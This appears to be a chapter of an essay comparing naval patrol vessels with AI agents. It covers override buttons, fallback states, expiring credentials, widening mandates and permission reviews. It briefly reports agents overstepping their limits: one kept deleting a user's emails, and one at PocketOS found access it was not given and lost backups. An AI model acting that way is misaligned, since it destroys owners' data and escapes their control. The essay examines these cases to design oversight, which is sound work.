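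Reversible actions leave the most room for error, because nobody has to notice them in advance. Yue's agent seems to have been moving emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have been able to get them back. An agent can also save a new version of a document instead of overwriting the old one.

Some actions can't be undone in this way. A company can restore a deleted customer list from a backup, but it can't take back one that the agent has emailed to a stranger. It may be able to recover a payment, but only if the bank or the recipient cooperates.

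It makes sense, then, for agents to request approval only for actions that nobody can reverse or usefully delay. Users would see fewer requests and might read them more carefully. Parkinson and colleagues also mention a 2026 proposal called the Irreversibility Budget, which adds up the loss that would remain after each of an agent's actions and limits the total within a set period. An agent with such a budget could tidy thousands of documents but would soon reach its limit if it sent or destroyed things.

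An attacker or a careless agent may still find an action that the owner has wrongly labelled reversible, as the loss of PocketOS's backups showed.

### Patrol craft with nobody aboard

Uncrewed boats fall between a patrol vessel and an AI agent. They move slowly enough that there is usually some time to react. But nobody is on board to take the helm, so a person elsewhere has to send commands over a radio or satellite link.

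Two US Navy tests in California in 2025 showed how this can go wrong. On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor. The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy was off, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* records that the drone reportedly received an inadvertent command, accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled the captain out, and he or she declined medical attention. The Navy ended the test early, DefenseScoop reported.

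The following month, in a separate test, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters.

The people towing the first boat were only a rope's length away and still couldn't prevent the accident. The remote link may have caused it, since a link that lets an operator stop a boat usually also lets someone start it by mistake. In the second test, one boat stopped in the path of another that was still moving. So besides a remote stop, a boat needs a safe place to stop, and those nearby need to know it has stopped.

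Commercial shipping now has international guidance on these problems. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for ships that can operate to some degree without human interaction. The code took effect on 1 July as a voluntary measure, and a mandatory version should come into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). It applies to cargo ships and excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so a navy's uncrewed patrol craft will not have to follow even the mandatory version.

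The main provisions on intervention appear in the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*:

- A human master is responsible for the ship at all times and must have the means to intervene. The master may work ashore, but has to be aboard if anyone else is.
- The override for the navigation system should be simple to use, independent of the system it controls and able to take effect immediately.
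- Only one place can control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre ashore must clearly display which one it is.
- If the ship can no longer operate within its planned limits, it should enter a fallback state, a condition chosen and tested in advance that avoids harm to people, other ships and the environment.
- If the connection fails or deteriorates, there should be measures to deal with this, including entering a fallback state where necessary.

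da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, sums up the change in the master's position as "The office remains; its geography changes." This change has been under way for some time. Regulators in Britain accepted that cameras with an all-round view, night vision and trained operators ashore could replace a lookout on deck, as Zoldi, in *Maritime Autonomy’s Legal Crossroads*, describes.

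A person ashore may still struggle to take over. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) draws on an advanced draft of the code and sees a contradiction between defining a ship as autonomous and requiring constant human oversight. Under the final code, operators are expected to be ready to take over at any time, and should first have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation. Even on board, the Manawanui's captain had only 39 seconds between reaching the bridge and the ship hitting the reef.

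### What an agent's owner can borrow from the code

The most useful idea for AI agents is probably the independent override. For an agent, this would be a separate button that ends the process and revokes the credentials. A stop command typed into the agent's chat window is not independent, because it passes through the software and the model it is meant to stop. The button would also work when the owner has misunderstood the problem, as the override button on the McCain would have if anyone had pressed it. The owner should test it regularly, and from a phone.

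An agent also needs a fallback state, because stopping at an arbitrary moment can do damage. If an owner ends the process while an agent is moving a company's files to a new server, some files may be on both servers and one may be half written. A better fallback would be to finish or reverse the current step, make no further requests, save a record and alert the owner. But this relies on the agent's software working properly, so the owner still needs to be able to end the process abruptly if the agent doesn't stop.

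Most agents have no equivalent of the rule on lost contact. A drone boat's software can detect that it has lost its radio link, but nothing usually prompts an agent to check whether its owner is still there. If Yue's phone had run out of battery, her agent would have kept deleting.

Credentials that expire, which Parkinson and colleagues propose for other reasons, could fix this. The owner could issue a credential that works for five minutes and have separate software renew it only while someone is watching. If the person leaves or the connection fails, the agent loses its access within five minutes. This would be too slow to prevent an incident like PocketOS, and it would be a nuisance for work meant to run overnight, but it would limit how long an unattended agent can keep making the same mistake.

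The code also addresses how many ships one person can supervise. If a company wants a shore centre approved to control one ship to take on a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind that approval. The owner of an AI agent, however, can start more agents without anyone checking whether the person supervising the first can supervise them all.

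## Why narrow mandates widen

The owner of an AI agent can also give it new work without anyone checking that the agent is still suitable. The sixth premise of the argument for small platforms is that a mandate stays as narrow as the owner first made it. If the mandate widens, safety checks made for the original task no longer cover what the agent does. The same can happen to ships. The Australian government bought the Arafura class for police work, and people have proposed other uses for it ever since.

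### Australia's Arafura class

In 2017 the Australian government approved 12 Arafura-class OPVs to replace 13 smaller patrol boats. The Australian National Audit Office's *Project Data Summary Sheet* (2025) describes their main role as constabulary. The German shipbuilder Lürssen based them on a class with anti-ship missiles that it had built for Brunei. *Australia's Ghost Fleet* (Hellyer, 2024) reports that the Australian navy left out the missiles and chose a 40 mm gun instead of the design's 57 mm one.

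Proposals to put missiles back began before the first ship was finished. Marcus Hellyer, then at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, suggested separate versions for attacking ships, hunting submarines, air defence and mine warfare. His plan would have given the class four new jobs, even though he praised the defence department for resisting "scope creep" and said no single ship should do everything.

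Willis, the naval officer who compared E-boats with PT boats, also wanted missiles on the Arafuras. Navies sent their policing gunboats into combat in the First World War, and more sailors died on minor warships than on major ones. Willis expects this to happen again, and would rather arm the ships and train their crews beforehand. Arming all 12 Arafuras would have roughly doubled the number of Australian surface ships with guided weapons.

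Defence Connect's response, *‘Upgunned’ OPVs are still only constabulary vessels*, accepts some of Hellyer's points but argues that extra weapons would not turn a patrol ship into a proper warship. It adds that the navy already expected the class to replace about 26 vessels of four types, including minehunters and survey ships. The mandate was evidently widening even without the missiles.

The table shows how official plans for the class changed.

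| Date | Ships planned | Role | Main gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 12 | Policing | 40 mm |
| January 2021 | 12, plus new mine-warfare ships of the same design | Policing, with mine warfare for the new ships | 40 mm |
| June 2021 | No change | No change | 25 mm, as a stopgap |
| February 2024 | 6 | Policing and work with neighbouring countries | Search for a new gun abandoned |
| April 2026 | 6 | Patrol and reconnaissance for the navy | None on the last four ships |
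| May 2026 | 6 | Mainly policing, with mine clearance and survey work later | None on the last four ships |

The 2024 changes followed a review of the surface fleet led by William Hilarides, a retired American vice-admiral. The review, published in the Australian Department of Defence's *Enhanced Lethality Surface Combatant Fleet* (2024), calls the OPV "an inefficient use of resources" for policing and prefers a smaller patrol boat, the Evolved Cape class. It also found that an Arafura could not defend itself well enough to fight alongside frigates and destroyers. It recommended buying six instead of 12 and concentrating on policing and regional visits.

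Yet the reviewers who narrowed the mandate also invited the navy to widen it again by asking for an investigation into what else the ships could do. As built, the ships could neither clear mines nor carry out military surveys. If other roles proved feasible, Cape-class boats would take over the policing.

Hellyer concluded that a medium-sized navy could not afford to spend nearly A$4.7 billion on 12 ships that could not fight a war. He may be right, but he judged the ships by a job the government had not bought them to do.

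After the government accepted the cut, the navy gave up looking for a new main gun and stopped work on the 25 mm stopgap. The defence department spent A$359.4 million on reducing the project in 2024–25, according to ANAO, and by then the first ship had arrived 37 months late.

In February 2026 Rear Admiral Michael Houghton told a Senate hearing that the last four ships would have no gun, according to Defence Connect's *Navy leaders clarify drone integration plan for Arafura Class OPVs*. So at most two ships have the 25 mm gun the navy lists for the class, and the audit data are inconsistent about the second. The chief of navy, Vice Admiral Mark Hammond, told the hearing that a main gun was still under consideration and called the ship "the ideal platform" for using drones.

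Two months later the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026) gave the Arafuras a patrol and reconnaissance role and linked civil enforcement to the Cape class instead. The program included planned spending of A$2.6 billion to A$3.1 billion on the Arafuras over ten years. But when the Royal Australian Navy commissioned the second ship in May, it still described policing as the ship's main focus (*HMAS Eyre*). The same page says the ship will later support mine-clearing equipment.

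Mine clearance has thus returned to the plans. The government had announced a mine-warfare version in 2021 but later dropped it. One likely reason for the return is that Australia's ageing minehunters will have no direct replacement (Naval News, *Australian Defence Strategy 2026 Spends Big On Submarines, Frigates*, 2026). The builders have launched the third Arafura (Australian Department of Defence, 2026), and the first is due to move to Cairns in early 2027 (Australian Defence Magazine, *HMAS Cairns to receive patrol vessels*, 2026).

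### India's navy and coast guard

India's navy and coast guard disagreed about what a patrol ship was for. The navy put a 76 mm gun on each of its OPVs, while the coast guard gave its OPVs a 30 mm gun and a couple of machine guns. The Business Standard editorial *Lacking firepower* (2020) describes the dispute and sides with the navy.

The coast guard had 2.3 million square kilometres of sea to watch and expected to meet lightly armed smugglers and illegal fishermen. It wanted ships that could stay at sea for a long time, and it preferred to spend money on more ships and crews than on heavy guns, which also need expensive radar and control systems. This reasoning is close to Grove's case for the constabulary ship.

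The navy had barely 140 warships and wanted 200. The coast guard is supposed to fight alongside it in a war, so the navy wanted coast guard ships that could help in battle instead of needing protection. One senior admiral said, "Nobody can take seriously a gunboat that has just a 30 mm gun." At 2,000 tonnes, the ships had room for bigger guns.

Leaving a large hull almost unarmed seems wasteful when ships are scarce, and if the government will send coast guard crews to war anyway, they will suffer for the money it saved on weapons and training. But money spent on guns and combat training is not available for patrols, and a ship escorting a convoy cannot inspect trawlers. The choice depends largely on whether the government would send the coast guard into battle, which neither service can decide alone.

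The editorial also argues that terrorism has made heavier guns necessary, but its two examples, the suicide attack on USS Cole in 2000 and the attack on Mumbai in 2008, support this only weakly. The Cole was a destroyer with a five-inch gun and missiles, and the bombers still reached it in a small boat. The Mumbai attackers hijacked an Indian fishing boat, so stopping them at sea would have depended more on inspecting the right boat than on firepower.

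### Adding means and adding tasks

In both countries, the pressure arose because a job needed doing and a ship was already there or on order. A new minehunter needs its own budget and takes years to build, whereas a patrol ship already has a crew and a flight deck. People give such a platform tasks it was not designed for, especially once they trust it.

That trust may come from easier work. Summer Yue's agent had done well on a small test inbox before she used it on her real one. HMS Trent was in the Caribbean to catch drug smugglers when Britain sent it into a territorial dispute.

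An owner can widen a mandate by adding means or by adding tasks, and the dangers are different. If the navy fitted missiles to an Arafura, its crew could sink a warship, deliberately or by mistake, even if their orders stayed the same. If the navy instead sent the ship into contested waters without missiles, the crew could do no more direct damage than before, but they might be unable to defend themselves, and their arrival might provoke someone. The mismatch between the ship's task and its weapons would also become a reason to add missiles later, which is roughly what Willis argues.

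Suppose a company has an agent that reads server logs and reports faults. Letting it restart the servers gives it a new capability. Asking it to say which employees are behaving suspiciously gives it a new task, but it needs no new access if the information is already in the logs. Someone reviewing its permissions would see no change, even though a wrong answer could now get an employee fired.

Assigning a task without the means to do it is riskier with an AI agent than with a patrol ship, because the agent may find the missing access elsewhere, as an agent at PocketOS did.

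### Permissions that nobody uses

Adding new equipment to a ship takes months and money, and it may not work. The Australian navy cancelled the 40 mm gun for its offshore patrol vessels in 2021 and gave up looking for a permanent replacement in 2024. By contrast, an administrator can widen an agent's access by changing one setting, and the agent can use the new access immediately.

Software accounts often have far more access than they use. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of their permissions. The figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. Joy Chik of Microsoft presented it in a blog post that also announced new security features, so the company had a commercial interest in the problem. Owners may not be able to remove the other 99% safely, because some permissions are for emergencies,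 such as restoring a backup.

*Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, by Igibek Koishybayev and colleagues (2022), reports that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. A workflow is an automated job, such as testing new code. These workflows could change the repository when read-only access would have been enough, mainly because most people had left a default setting unchanged. GitHub has since made read-only access the default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts.

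Neither study was about AI agents, and neither shows access growing over time. Most of the GitHub workflows had too much access from the start. This is arguably worse for the sixth premise than gradual growth would be, because a mandate that starts out broad can't stay narrow.

Agents tend to keep permissions they don't need because nobody notices them. When a missing permission stops an agent's work, someone complains that day, but an extra permission has no visible effect until somebody misuses it. An unneeded gun on a ship is harder for the navy to overlook because it regularly needs maintenance, ammunition and trained sailors.

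### Drexler's services and Branwen's agents

Before companies had many AI agents to sell, people were already arguing about whether AI systems would stay narrow. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made the case for narrow systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a particular kind of task, such as translating documents or designing computer chips, with limited time and resources.

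Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving and eventually cover almost any task. Drexler therefore thought people could get the benefits of very advanced AI without building a single general agent with long-term goals of its own, though he did not claim that nobody would build one.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that narrow tools would lose out. A tool AI gives advice, and a person decides what to do with it. Branwen saw two pressures against keeping it that way:

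- People are slow and expensive, so a company that lets its AI act directly will tend to beat one that waits for human approval.
- A system that can choose its own actions can also learn and reason better, because it can decide what to read, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem. Even an owner who only wants good advice therefore has a reason to build an agent.

Much of the disagreement is about who coordinates the work. If planning a business trip takes five separate services, somebody has to pass information between them and decide what comes next. A person can do this, but it is tedious, and a company that automates it has built something very like an agent.

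The market in 2026 has elements of both ideas. Parkinson and colleagues cite a count of tens of thousands of servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Many provide a limited set of functions, much as Drexler's services would. But customers typically connect them to a general-purpose agent, which chooses among them. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity and a specific scope, but Parkinson and colleagues point out that this is hard with a general-purpose agent.

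Branwen's first pressure is also visible in how companies treat human approval. In a post about a new "auto mode" for Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users of the coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, and its title described the mode as "a safer way to skip permissions". So far, Branwen seems to have judged what customers want better than Drexler did, although Drexler's bounded services survive as the tools that agents use.

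### The EU's exemption for narrow tasks

The EU AI Act gives companies a reason to keep some systems narrow. It puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in areas such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. Article 6 exempts a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, one of which is that it is meant to perform "a narrow procedural task".

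The Act's introductory text gives examples, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicates among a large number of applications. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to assess things like their behaviour or performance at work, can never use the exemption. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, decides whether it qualifies. The provider has to document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database.

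The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for these areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so companies have more time before the exemption matters in practice.

Suppose an employer buys a tool that finds duplicate job applications and later uses it to rank the applicants. Ranking applicants is not a narrow procedural task and would probably involve profiling. Under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which include managing risks, keeping technical records and designing the system so that people can oversee it. If the seller adds the ranking feature, the seller loses the exemption and must meet those duties. The authorities can review a provider's claim to be exempt and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

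This approach has an advantage over checking permissions because it covers new tasks as well as new means. The employer's tool may have had access to every application from the start, so only its purpose has changed. But somebody still has to notice the change, and with a general-purpose agent, the employer could make it by adding a sentence to the instructions, perhaps without realising that this had any legal effect.

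### Expiry dates, owners and reviews

An owner can slow this widening by giving every extra permission an expiry date. GitHub, for example, already lets an app get a token that expires after one hour and works only on named repositories.

Expiry helps much less if people renew everything. Suppose a team gives its agent two extra permissions a month, each lasting three months, and the owner renews a fraction *q* of them whenever they expire. After two years, the expected number of extra permissions is

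6 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*⁷).

The 6 is the number of permissions the team adds in three months, and each later term is the number that have survived one more renewal than those in the term before.

| Share renewed each time | Extra permissions after two years |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 93% | 38 |
| All | 48 |

If owners renew permissions as readily as Claude Code's users approve requests, expiry removes only about a fifth of the build-up of permissions. Expiry works better when the person renewing a permission has to say what the agent used it for in the past three months.

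That person should be a named owner responsible for the agent's original job. India's coast guard illustrates why. In its early years, an admiral ran it and most of its crew were sailors on loan from the navy. By 2020 it had its own staff, and its last two heads had come from within the service. According to a Business Standard editorial, the navy could influence the coast guard's choice of ships only up to a point. The editorial treats this as a problem, but an organisation with its own mission is better placed to refuse extra roles. Similarly, a team that relies on an agent for invoices has more reason than a central IT department trying to cut costs to refuse a request to make the agent answer customers.

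Reviews can also remove accumulated permissions. Parkinson and colleagues suggest regularly checking an agent's records, then proposing that the owner remove permissions the agent has not used and make permanent those it keeps requesting. They warn that frequent use shows that an agent needs a permission, but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time. Owners also have to look at the additions together, since permissions that are each reasonable may be too broad in combination.

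Australia's review of its surface fleet had two features worth copying. The government chose an outsider to lead it, and the reviewers could recommend cutting the programme as well as changing it. But the review came more than six years after the government approved the ships, when cutting the order was already expensive. Removing an agent's unneeded permissions takes little effort, so its owner can do it every few months. The reviewer should also compare the agent's recent work with a written description of its original task, because a list of permissions won't show that a log-reading agent has started assessing employees.
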